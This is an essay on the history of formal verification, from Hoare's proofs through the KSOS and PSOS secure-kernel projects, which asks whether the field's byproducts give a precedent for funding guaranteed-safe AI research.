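# Byproducts of Formal Methods as a Precedent for Provable AI Safety

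## What formal methods promised, what they delivered, and the argument for AI

Formal methods are mathematically precise ways of specifying computer systems and reasoning about them. They rest on the idea that a program is a text with an exact meaning, so a person should be able to deduce what it will do without running it. Xavier Leroy's 2021 Collège de France lecture, *How can we reason about software?*, traces the field to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Many who followed them hoped to prove ordinary software correct, down to the machine it runs on. They did not get there, but tools that came out of the attempt are now widely used. Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI, and the history of formal methods is an obvious place to look for what their research would be worth if it also missed its main goal.

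### A program and its proof

Hoare's example was division by repeated subtraction. Given two nonnegative whole numbers x and y, the program sets r to x and q to 0. Then, while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and the program stops with quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote specifications in the form P {Q} R. P is the precondition, which holds before the program Q starts, and R is the postcondition, which holds when Q finishes. For division the precondition is just "true", since any nonnegative inputs will do, and the postcondition is

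x = r + y × q, and r < y.

Testing can confirm this for 17 and 5 or any other pair we try, but the proof covers every pair. The proof uses the equation x = r + y × q, which holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. At the start, r = x and q = 0, so the equation is true. Each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, and (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q, so the equation stays true. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which gives r < y. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

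The proof doesn't show that the program terminates, and when y = 0 the program subtracts 0 forever. Hoare's theorem still holds, because P {Q} R is a claim only about runs that finish. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) had already shown how to prove termination by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. Here r works, provided y is above 0. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives the same program for Why3, a modern verification tool, with a precondition that the divisor is positive and a note that r is the decreasing quantity. Floyd also foresaw such tools. He attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart, and noticed that a programmer need tag only the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop. A "verifying program" could then fill in the rest by mechanical theorem proving.

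A full correctness proof shows that code meets a complete specification of its behaviour on every input. Complete specifications are harder to write than they look. For example, a program that sets x to 0, y to 1, and q and r to 0 satisfies Hoare's postcondition without dividing anything, because the specification doesn't forbid overwriting the inputs. (Filliâtre's version rules this out by making the inputs constants.) Anyone would spot the problem in a program this small, but they might miss a similar one in the specification of a web browser. The specification is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the hardware, the compiler and the proof checker. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof's conclusion to hold.

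### The ambition and where it stands

Hoare wanted the program, the compiler and the hardware all proved correct, so that confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Below, "the grand ambition" means this goal of full correctness proofs for general software. Hoare's axioms left out arrays, files and parallel execution, he thought pointers and jumps would be really difficult, and he expected no widespread use before much more powerful proof techniques existed. He still argued on economic grounds that "the practical advantages of program proving will eventually outweigh the difficulties", because programmers often spent more than half of a project on testing and errors found later cost even more.

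Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, listed successes in aircraft, railways, cloud services and storm barriers, but found no systematic use of formal methods in daily software development. They thought the gap between research and industry might even be widening, because industry had moved on to new technology each time researchers took a step towards it. They added that many of the successes depended on one academic who pushed hard and adapted the tools to one company's code.

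Some successes also faded. From 1980 to 1993, Oxford University and IBM worked on formal specifications for CICS, an IBM transaction system of more than half a million lines of code that banks and retailers relied on. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, report strong evidence that the method caught problems earlier. The collaboration won a Queen's Award in 1992. But when several participants met again in 2011, they found that the IBM laboratory hardly used the notation anymore. Jones and a colleague attribute this to supporters moving on and less sympathetic managers choosing the methods for later releases.

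Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) still had to argue in *Software is Infrastructure* that formal verification is worth the time and skill it takes, citing an estimate that software failures cost the United States 1.56 trillion dollars in 2022. AI systems that write proofs may change that calculation. There is little sign that they have yet changed how most companies build most software, so the ambition seems unmet in 2026.

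### What came out instead

A byproduct is a usable result of a research effort other than its stated goal. Five kinds matter most here.

- Type systems are rules that a compiler checks automatically to exclude certain classes of error, such as adding a number to a name.
- Static analysers examine code without running it. Some of them use abstract interpretation, which means running a program on approximations of its values so that the approximations cover every real execution; engineers used one such tool, Astrée, on portions of the code of the Airbus A380.
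- Hardware model checking is the use on chip designs of model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states of a system for a violation of a property.
- Proof assistants are software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted program checks. Jones and Thomas credit Robin Milner's LCF system as the model for many of them.
- Verified kernels are operating-system cores with proofs of correctness, of which seL4 is the best known.

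Many of these tools rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. Verified kernels come closest to the grand ambition because they involve full proofs, though only of a small, carefully chosen piece of software. Most of the rest is closer to lightweight formal methods, which apply automatic tools to part of a system or to some of its properties.

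One drawback of automation is the false alarm, a warning about a fault that cannot occur. Suppose an analyser records only the range of each variable in Hoare's program. It records that r and y are both at least 0, but not that y ≤ r inside the loop, so it warns that r − y might go negative, even though it cannot. The analyser is still sound, meaning that it never misses a fault of the kind it covers. Much of the practical history of these tools concerns how many false alarms programmers will tolerate and how much soundness toolmakers will give up to reduce them.

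### Guaranteed-safe AI

The AI proposal is similarly ambitious. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence. They write, "Regardless of how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood." Checking a proof also takes little compute, whoever produced it. People could therefore require an AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, even if nobody understands the system.

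*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of ideas its name and standard definition. Guaranteed-safe AI research seeks quantitative safety guarantees from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Hoare's scheme already had a specification and a proof. The world model is new, and it does the job that a precondition does for a division program, on a vastly larger scale.

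One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI system designs the sequences, and before the machine makes each one, the verifier must establish that its risk of harm is below a set bound. The specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and nobody has a complete one.

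Nora Ammann, a co-author who defended the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks a complete model is unnecessary. To guarantee that a virus will not infect a person, she argues, it would be enough to show that no protein of the virus can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The check is conservative, and she grants that it would also block some helpful gene therapies. A sound static analyser similarly accepts false alarms to avoid missing real errors. The specification of Dalrymple and colleagues requires more than her check would provide, because a toxin can do harm without any virus entering a cell.

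The guarantee can vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee up to a proof that people can read and check themselves, and count the top three as strong. They also account for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent with an error rate of one in a million, but about 37 per cent with one in a thousand, even if the proof is correct.

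Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI safety himself, makes this criticism in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, saying that proofs provide assurance between the implementation and the specification, but none between the specification and the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, sees a substantial difficulty at each gap between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That seems right, but it does not make the assumptions any easier to get right.

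### The precedent argument

Even if the sceptics are right about the main goal, the history above provides an argument for the research. The argument has five premises.

1. The grand ambition of formal methods failed.
2. The byproducts were valuable.
3. The ambition caused them, in the sense that without it they would have come much later or not at all.
4. Guaranteed-safe AI is similar enough to formal methods for the pattern to repeat.
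5. Its byproducts would arrive in time, and would bear on the risks from AI.

If all five hold, guaranteed-safe AI has a good fallback payoff (the value a research programme yields if it misses its main goal), so someone who expects it to fail could still want to fund it.

The last three premises come in degrees, and the discounts multiply. To use made-up numbers, suppose the byproducts of formal methods were worth 100 units. If half of that value would not have appeared without the programme (the counterfactual share), half of that share carries over to AI, and a fifth of what is left arrives in time and on target, the fallback payoff is 5 units. So even a strong record on the second premise, which enthusiasts tend to emphasize, leaves the size of the payoff largely unsettled.

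The first two premises look fairly safe, provided "failed" means only that general software was never proved correct. The third is much weaker. A compiler writer has good reasons to want type checks even if nobody hopes to prove whole programs correct, and Hoare himself asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof.

On the fourth premise, guaranteed-safe AI most resembles formal methods when it verifies software and chips, which is the same work with AI doing the labour. Building models of molecules, power grids or people is a different activity, and we can learn little from type systems about what a failed attempt at it would leave behind. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the two critiques Ammann took most seriously, illustrates the contrast with the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but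 gave no assurance about the landing. The programme is also small so far. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has between 10 and 100 full-time staff.

The fifth premise has no counterpart in the early history of formal methods, since nobody in 1969 was working to a deadline. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but doubts that it will help soon enough with modelling and specification, which he thinks are harder. If that help has to come from a superintelligent system, it will come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants for modelling well before that point, and says people can reasonably disagree about the timing. The relevance of the byproducts to AI risk is easier to defend. Dougherty reports that a researcher in AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) told him "my survival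 plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, and a verified version would be useful to that researcher whether or not verified AI succeeds.

No published statement of all five premises together has turned up, and the closest arguments leave out the history or use it differently. Dalrymple and colleagues write that "quick partial successes in GS AI are both plausible and useful", and name provably compliant cybersecurity, geofencing, remote kill switches, and verified sensors and actuators as things that may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. Ammann also expects significant value from partial solutions, mainly from securing critical infrastructure. She cites seL4 and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to remove exploitable bugs, as evidence that verification works but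 has so far taken too much labour to scale. Singh and Chawla, in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, base their argument on what formal methods can do directly for AI models.

When the history does come up, it tends to count against the programme. Replying to Dickson, Omohundro granted that the low adoption of formal methods is some evidence of big challenges, but answered that conditions are changing because more powerful adversaries are coming and AI systems are getting much better at mathematics. So the precedent argument is largely a reconstruction. It is about results that nobody set out to get, whereas kill switches and verified sensors are smaller goals that their proponents picked in advance, and each can be judged on its merits. Hoare also predicted that program proving would have side benefits, including better documentation and programs that are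 easier to move between machines, but neither of these is among the five kinds of byproduct that people now point to.

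## Theory: why full proofs stalled and weaker guarantees spread

Type systems, static analysers and hardware model checkers do nearly all the work on each new program or chip automatically, while people have had to do much of the work for full correctness proofs. Theory offers an explanation for why the automatic tools ended up with weaker guarantees, starting with a limit on what any machine can decide.

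### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which a tool can easily check.

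No tool can always tell whether a program will ever commit a fault such as reading past the end of an array. Suppose one could. For any program P that uses no arrays, we could build a new program that runs P and then reads the eleventh element of a ten-element array. The new program commits the fault if and only if P finishes, so the tool would also tell us whether P finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

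So no automatic tool can be sound, free of false alarms and certain to finish on every program. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that a tool can instead ask a person for help, handle only some programs, or sometimes raise a false alarm or run forever. They treat soundness as a requirement, but note that in practice a tool may be sound only for part of a language, or only under assumptions that someone has to check by other means.

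Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works on all programs, but their results are compatible with a separate proof for every program that anyone actually wants to run. Hoare's division program, for example, has one. David Crocker, who runs a verification company, complained on a system-safety mailing list in *Fetzer* (2019) that people had told him several times that the halting problem proves "you can't prove software is correct". On the same list, Peter Ladkin pointed out that one step of logic proves that any program meets a specification that is true whatever happens. Nobody wants such a specification, but the example does refute the claim that verification is impossible.

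Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a tool could in principle try every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, far too many to try. The theorem therefore explains why nobody has built an automatic verifier for all software, but not why proofs took so much human work. If each program had needed only five minutes of human help, the theorem would still hold and Hoare would have got most of what he wanted.

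### Proofs that nobody reads

The best-known attack on full program proofs was De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). It argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have heard the proof, refereed it, found other proofs, generalized the result and used it, not because a chain of logical steps exists. In one of its examples, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. Then a third group produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese team withdrew to think about it.

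They thought program proofs would never get this treatment, because the proof of even a small program can run to dozens of pages of shallow calculation. "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification," they wrote. They also thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, and that if one existed it would only ever print "NOT VERIFIED", since every large program has flaws.

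They also had objections that don't depend on readers. People's requirements are informal, so at least one step from the requirement to the program must be informal. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and they change daily or hourly. They saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a program that differs by a single line. They also noted that nobody had verified a working system.

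*Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a teaching note from Edinburgh, observes that the evidence for these claims was informal argument from experience plus one short example. In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport said he thought De Millo et al. made some excellent observations but set up a false choice between ignoring verification altogether and accepting a version that only its most naive supporters believed in. That seems fair, although Lamport adds that there were quite a few of them.

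The claim that people must read a proof to believe it has held up worst. With a proof assistant, people need to read only the statement of the theorem and, once, the checker. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about AI-written proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro made.

Automation also went much further than De Millo and colleagues expected. In avionics work that Urban and Miné describe, engineers prove properties of individual C functions, and an SMT solver proves 95 per cent of the resulting logical conditions without help. AI systems may now be automating much of the remaining work. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, while OpenAI checked it in the proof assistant Lean in 17 hours. His estimate relies on a guess that a page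 of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, and he compares human labour with machine time without including the cost of the machine time. Even if his estimate is 100 times too high, tedium is no longer a strong objection to formal proof.

De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no community could form around formal proofs, because nobody would want to reuse anyone else's. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, has passed 1.6 million lines according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026). Mathlib refutes the prediction for mathematics, where a lemma is useful to many people, but it is weaker evidence about programs, since a proof about one company's billing system is of little use to another.

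There was also now an example of a verified system. *Program Verification*, by Boyer and Moore, reports that the largest program mechanically verified at the time was a communications interface to a computer network, with more than 4,200 lines of executable code. This answers the complaint that there were no examples, but not the doubt about scale, because most commercial software is far larger.

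### Objections that survive

The informal step from what people want to what the specification requires is as much of a problem in 2026 as in 1979. Kleppmann expects it to become the main difficulty as proving gets cheaper. Crocker's partial answer is that a specification should be much shorter than the program and therefore contain fewer errors. This is right for a sorting routine or a compiler, but it helps less with the railway payroll, where most of the 3,000 rates would also have to appear in the specification.

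Jones and Thomas report that a partial verification of about 100,000 lines of protection software for the Sizewell-B nuclear reactor took from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. The supplier had already written the software when the verification began. A review by the operator blamed the high cost largely on translating the specification documents into a formal notation by hand, an expense that a better theorem prover would not have removed.

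Ten AI agents recently built and proved lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, with no human writing the proofs. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes asks what "verified as correct" covers and quotes a main theorem about decompressing what the program has compressed. A guarantee that the data come back unchanged would, by itself, also hold for a program that copies its input without compressing it. A reader has to look at all the theorems to know what the agents proved.

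The objection about changing programs still partly holds. Every change requires a new proof, but if machines write most of the proofs, the burden falls on whoever keeps the specification up to date.

### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, which people can reason about deductively, but a program is a causal model of such a structure, and people cannot prove by deduction how a causal system will behave. He concluded that verification as a general and completely reliable guarantee of program performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

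William Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) lists 14 letters to the journal about Fetzer's article in 1989 alone. In one of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a parody, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised one. Hoare's 1969 statement of the ambition includes the phrase "with mathematical certainty", which Fetzer attacked, but it also includes a proviso about the electronics that is close to what Fetzer wanted people to admit.

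Lawrence Paulson, who co-signed another of the letters, returned to the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He observes that theorems about the orbits of planets are also theorems about a model, and that physicists use them successfully. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing. The developers of seL4 still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the interface they verified is the one they intended.

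Fetzer was right, but few people denied his point. The useful version of his objection is about how closely the model in a proof matches the machine, and the mismatch can be mundane. Bernardi and colleagues write the factorial function in almost identical text in Haskell and OCaml, then compute the factorial of 30 in each. Haskell returns 265252859812191058636308480000000, which is correct. OCaml returns 458793068007522304, because its ordinary whole numbers have a fixed size and wrap around. A proof that treats whole numbers as unlimited in size is valid for the Haskell program but misleading for the OCaml one.

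Engineers can close gaps like this because someone designed the hardware to match a written description. Cells and people weren't designed that way, so Fetzer's objection is much stronger against guaranteed-safe AI's world models of them than it ever was against programs.

### Four ways to ask for less

If full proofs take too much labour and no tool can automate everything, the remaining option is to weaken the goal. This short C function, which finds the position of the largest element in an array `a` of length `n`, shows what is lost with each weaker goal.

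```
int largest(int a[], int n) {
    int m = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > a[m]) m = i;
    return m;
}
```

On the array 3, 8, 5 it returns 1, because C counts positions from 0. A full specification has the precondition that n is at least 1 and the array has n elements. The postcondition is that m lies between 0 and n − 1 and a[k] ≤ a[m] for every position k.

The proof follows Hoare's pattern. Before each pass of the loop, m is the position of a largest element among the first i. If a[i] is greater than a[m], it is greater than everything before it, so setting m to i keeps the claim true. If not, m was already right. The loop stops because n − i falls by 1 on each pass, and i then equals n, so the claim covers the whole array. Without the precondition the result would be false, since for an empty array the function returns position 0, which doesn't exist.

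Type systems restrict the language. Their rules concern only the text of the program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to checking them, and they exclude some programs that would have run without errors. Stronger type systems can express "this number is a valid position in that array", but the programmer then often has to supply part of the proof, which brings back the labour of writing proofs by hand.

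Abstract interpretation over-approximates, here perhaps with an interval calculation on `i` and `m`, and the price is false alarms.

Bounded model checking follows executions only up to a fixed length. It turns them into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the specification. It is good at finding bugs that show up early in a run, but it can't prove there are none later.

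With partial specification, people prove one property they care about and leave the rest unproved. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing argued for this approach under the name of lightweight formal methods.

| Method | What it would establish for `largest` | Human cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Every call passes an array of whole numbers and a whole number | Declaring the types and rewriting code that the compiler rejects | Reading past the end of the array, for example after typing `i <= n` for `i < n` |
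| Abstract interpretation | No read falls outside the array, in any call the program can make | Almost none per program, apart from looking into false alarms | Wrong answers, for example after typing `<` for `>` in the comparison |
| Bounded model checking, up to five elements | The full specification holds for every array of one to five elements | Writing the full specification and choosing the bound | Faults that need a longer array, such as an 8-bit `i` that overflows after 127 |
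| Partial specification: "the result is a valid position" | The result is a valid position for every n from 1 up | A line each for the precondition, the postcondition and a fact about the loop | A valid but wrong position; a function that always returns 0 would pass |
| Full proof | The function stops and returns the position of a largest element, for every n from 1 up | The complete specification and the claim about the loop | Callers that pass the wrong n, and errors in the compiler, the hardware or the specification |

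The full proof looks easy here because the function has five lines and its specification fits in a sentence. As programs grow, the gap in effort between full proof and the weaker methods widens. Of the four weaker methods as set up here, only bounded model checking would catch the mistyped comparison, because someone had written the complete specification for it to check. The two most automatic methods check properties that come with the language, so nobody has to write them down for each program.

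### What the theory predicts

Urban and Miné note that abstract interpretation has shifted the effort from the user to the designer of the analysis. The same is true of type systems. A small team builds the tool once, and checking each further program takes very little effort, whereas a full proof takes work for every program and again after every change. In theory, then, byproducts should appear where someone can automate a weaker guarantee.

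Type systems, static analysers and hardware model checking fit this theory well. A verified component can fit too, if its interface is stable enough for many people to use it. The proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took a massive effort, but Urban and Miné note that avionics programmers can use the compiler without doing any proof work themselves. Proof assistants fit less easily, since every new theorem has required skilled human work. On this theory, they should have remained a specialist tool until proof writing was automated.

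The fit is only modest evidence for the theory, because anyone who knew which tools survived could have devised the prediction to match. AI provers offer a better test. If they make full proofs much easier to produce, the theory implies that full proofs will spread first to software with short, stable specifications, such as compression and cryptography, and last to software like payroll systems.

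None of this shows whether anyone will adopt a tool once it exists. Programmers may switch off even a sound, automatic analyser after repeated false alarms. Managers also have to want a tool. In a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing, thanked the journal for the article by De Millo and colleagues, the first he had enjoyed since joining its publisher in 1973. He found it useful because it explained why he did not need to look for formal proofs of his programs.

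## Project histories: secure operating systems from 1973 to seL4

The US Department of Defense wanted proofs because time-sharing let people with different security clearances use one computer, and it had no operating system that it trusted to keep their data apart. Its "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break into them, had penetrated every commercial system they attacked, according to *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980) by Walker, a Defense Department official. The military therefore kept separate machines for separate classification levels, or purged a machine before each change of level, which wasted many hours a day.

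Researchers proposed a security kernel, a small core that checks every attempt by a program to access data. If they could prove the core correct, bugs elsewhere in the system would not matter for security. Most of the projects took their definition of "secure" from a model by Bell and LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation. Its two main rules are that a program may not read data above its classification level or write data below it. A malicious program running at the Secret level can therefore read Secret files, but it cannot copy them into a Confidential file for someone else to collect.

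### PSOS and UCLA Secure Unix

SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, in 1973. The core team of five based the design on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name one object and list what the holder may do with it. The hardware had only two instructions for making capabilities. One created a new capability with every right, and the other copied an existing capability with the same rights or fewer. A program that could read and write a file could therefore give a helper program a read-only copy of its capability, and the helper could not restore the right to write.

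Capabilities were the lowest of 17 layers. Above them came memory, processes, directories and so on, up to the part that interprets users' requests. The team specified the layers in SPECIAL, a formal language it had designed. Each layer relied only on layers at or below it, so in principle people could prove the whole system secure in small steps.

They took very few of those steps. In *PSOS Revisited* (2003), two of the designers, Neumann and Feiertag, mention "some simple illustrative proofs" and write that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system. Nobody had built it either, so there was no code to prove. The National Security Agency (NSA) paid Ford Aerospace and Honeywell to study whether they could build it, and Honeywell went on to other systems that borrowed from the design. Work under the PSOS name ended in 1983. Neumann and Feiertag don't explain why, but they recall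 that demand for secure systems stayed surprisingly small and military research in the 1980s favoured small kernels enforcing the classification rules.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) got further with code. From 1974, with money from ARPA (later renamed DARPA), it built a secure kernel beneath a standard Unix interface. The team specified the kernel at several levels, from an abstract account of who may access what down to the Pascal code, and set out to prove that each level matched the one above. The work took four to five person-years. University of Washington's *Lecture 1*, course notes on verification, reports that the team finished over 90 per cent of the specification and under 20 per cent of the proof. Walker writes that the success of this prototype and a similar one at MITRE led the department to start a production system in 1977. The sponsors therefore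 started that system while most of the code proofs were still undone.

### KSOS

The production system, the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), was supposed to replace Unix in real use. Its sponsors included the NSA, ARPA and the Navy. Ford Aerospace won the contract after a paid design competition and subcontracted verification to SRI. We know a lot about what went wrong from its candid final report, *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS)* (1981).

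The team's main achievement was a proof about the design. An SRI tool read the kernel's specification and turned the classification rules into formulas, for example that one security level is no higher than another. A theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore then tried to prove each formula, usually overnight, because the computation was too heavy for the daytime. A run in November 1979 generated 1,827 formulas and left 521 unproved. By February 1980, after changes to the tool and the specification, 138 out of 1,596 were unproved. (Elsewhere in the report, Ford Aerospace gives 315 for a run a week earlier.)

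Some unproved formulas were true but too hard for the prover, some described harmless violations, and others pointed to real flaws. In the original specification, for instance, a program could learn from an error code whether a process existed at a higher security level. The tool found many such errors after the contractor, the subcontractor and the customer had all inspected the specification several times.

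The team also made a mistake in the other direction when it supplied unproved facts to help the prover. For several runs, these facts amounted to an assumption that programs could reach only objects at their own level, so the prover proved several formulas that it should not have.

The company completed only one proof about code, for a simplified version of the procedure that compares two security levels, and called it "very much a toy example". It blamed the budget in its executive summary but gave a longer list of reasons in later chapters. Staff had to travel to SRI to run the verification tools. The lower-level specifications were transcriptions of the code, which left a wide gap between them and the top-level specification. SPECIAL could not express some interactions between processes. The tool for generating the formulas needed in a code proof still did not work when SRI's contract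 ended. Ford Aerospace judged code proofs to be at least ten times as hard as design proofs. More code proofs would therefore have required funding for research as well as labour.

The money also ran out before anyone could rerun the design proof on the final specification, so the kernel that Ford Aerospace delivered had a proof only for an earlier version of its specification.

KSOS was also disappointingly slow. The goal was to be at most twice as slow as Unix, but Ford Aerospace estimated that KSOS was about ten times as slow. In *Unix (In)Security*, John Nagle (1985), who wrote the file system, puts it at a quarter of Unix's speed, possibly because he compared it with a different version of Unix. He blames the extra layer that imitated Unix and the computer's 64-kilobyte memory limit, which forced the team to strip out optimizations. Ford Aerospace estimated that the kernel alone was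 about 1.5 times as slow as Unix for equivalent work. The proofs did not slow the system at run time, but the team rejected ways around the memory limit for fear of security bugs.

Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, reports that KSOS development moved to another contractor, Logicon, and that Navy and Air Force "guard" systems ran on KSOS. A guard controls which messages may pass between networks with different classification levels. According to Nagle, by 1985 Logicon used only the kernel, without the Unix layer. A port to DEC's newer VAX computers was cancelled in September 1988, shortly after the first user logged in, along with many other military security projects.

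### SCOMP and the VAX security kernel

The Defense Department then wrote the more achievable part of this work into a standard. Its criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, effectively took their final form in 1983 (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). The highest class, A1, required a formal specification and proofs about the design, but not proofs about the code. Citing one of the editors, Perrine writes that experience with KSOS, SCOMP and the older Multics system substantially influenced the criteria.

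SCOMP, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, grew out of an Air Force effort in 1975 to improve the hardware beneath a security kernel. Honeywell added a protection module to one of its minicomputers and paid for some of the later software itself. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* describes SCOMP as the first commercially available formally verified operating system, and the first that evaluators examined against the A1 requirements. "Formally verified" here refers to the design, which is what A1 verification concerned. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a Naval Research Laboratory survey, reports that Honeywell had also reduced its compatibility goals, planning a minimal interface instead of a full imitation of Unix.

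DEC (Digital Equipment Corporation) also aimed for A1, with a security kernel that let several operating systems share one VAX computer. It cancelled the product around 1990, before general release, mainly for commercial reasons. The KSOS team had run out of money and working tools, whereas SCOMP and the VAX kernel were technically feasible but few customers would pay for that much assurance.

### What other people salvaged

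Participants' accounts are good evidence about why work stopped, and they can show that a later researcher took an idea from an earlier project. To judge whether someone else would have had the idea anyway, we have to look beyond these accounts to what people outside the projects were doing, and even then we can only guess.

**Noninterference.** Information can leak without a file being copied, as it did through the KSOS error code. It can also leak through timing. Suppose a Secret program either uses up its share of processor time or gives some of it away. An unclassified program that measures its own share receives one bit, and the two can repeat this for as long as they like. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a definition that covers such leaks. A Secret program does not interfere with an unclassified one if, for any run of the system, deleting everything the Secret program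 did would not change what the unclassified program observes.

Neumann and Feiertag, who helped run the PSOS project, list this work among its later activities. Since the dates also fit, this is strong evidence that the definition came from the project, but weaker evidence that it depended on PSOS. Butler Lampson had described the general problem of such leaks in 1973, so other people had a reason to look for a definition.

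**Verification tools.** SRI specified PSOS with a method that included SPECIAL, and extended that method in the project's last years. Neumann and Feiertag call PVS, a proof assistant from the same laboratory, its successor. The institutional link is hard to doubt, but they also say PVS had superseded most of what the older method could do, so people and experience may have carried over more than software.

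**Test cases from specifications.** In its summary, Ford Aerospace claims to have pioneered the generation of test cases from formal specifications, but its chapter on testing describes two failed attempts. The first was to expand the specifications automatically, which failed because the available software could not handle definitions that applied to only part of the text. The second was to check the order in which the kernel tested for errors, by making calls that each broke two conditions and noting which error the kernel reported. The team ran out of time for this and instead wrote its tests from the prose requirements, which worked better than it expected. So KSOS is poor evidence that this technique was a byproduct of formal methods.

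The documentary evidence is best for **separation kernels**, because their inventor named the failure he was responding to. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) started from programs that have to break the classification rules to work. A print spooler must run at the highest level to read everyone's files, but when it deletes a Confidential file after printing it, it writes to a lower level. KSOS therefore exempted such programs from the rules as "trusted processes". The guard was worse, since its purpose was to let approved messages pass from a high level to a low one. With exemptions like these, Rushby wrote, "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

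His solution was to imagine each component on its own computer, joined to the others only by specific wires. Most components then don't need to be trusted, and each trusted one, such as a file server, has its own requirements that people can state and prove. A separation kernel makes a single processor behave like that collection of computers. It enforces the separation and leaves the rest of the security policy to the components. Rockwell Collins later built such a kernel into the microcode of its AAMP7 processor and used a descendant of the Boyer–Moore prover to verify the design.

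Rushby did the work at Newcastle upon Tyne with British military funding, and he described it as partly a reworking of older approaches. The problem came from the American projects, but an outsider proposed this solution. A funder who counted only KSOS's own results would miss this kind of benefit.

In 2010, SRI and the University of Cambridge began work on CHERI, which adds capabilities to ordinary processors. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) names PSOS as a predecessor. Peter Neumann worked on both projects, and both designs use hardware tags to stop programs from forging capabilities. The link is therefore direct, but PSOS deserves only part of the credit. Cambridge had built its own capability computer, CAP, in the 1970s, and IBM was developing the System/38, a commercial machine with tagged capabilities, around the time SRI was designing PSOS. The idea of capability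 hardware would probably have been available in 2010 without PSOS.

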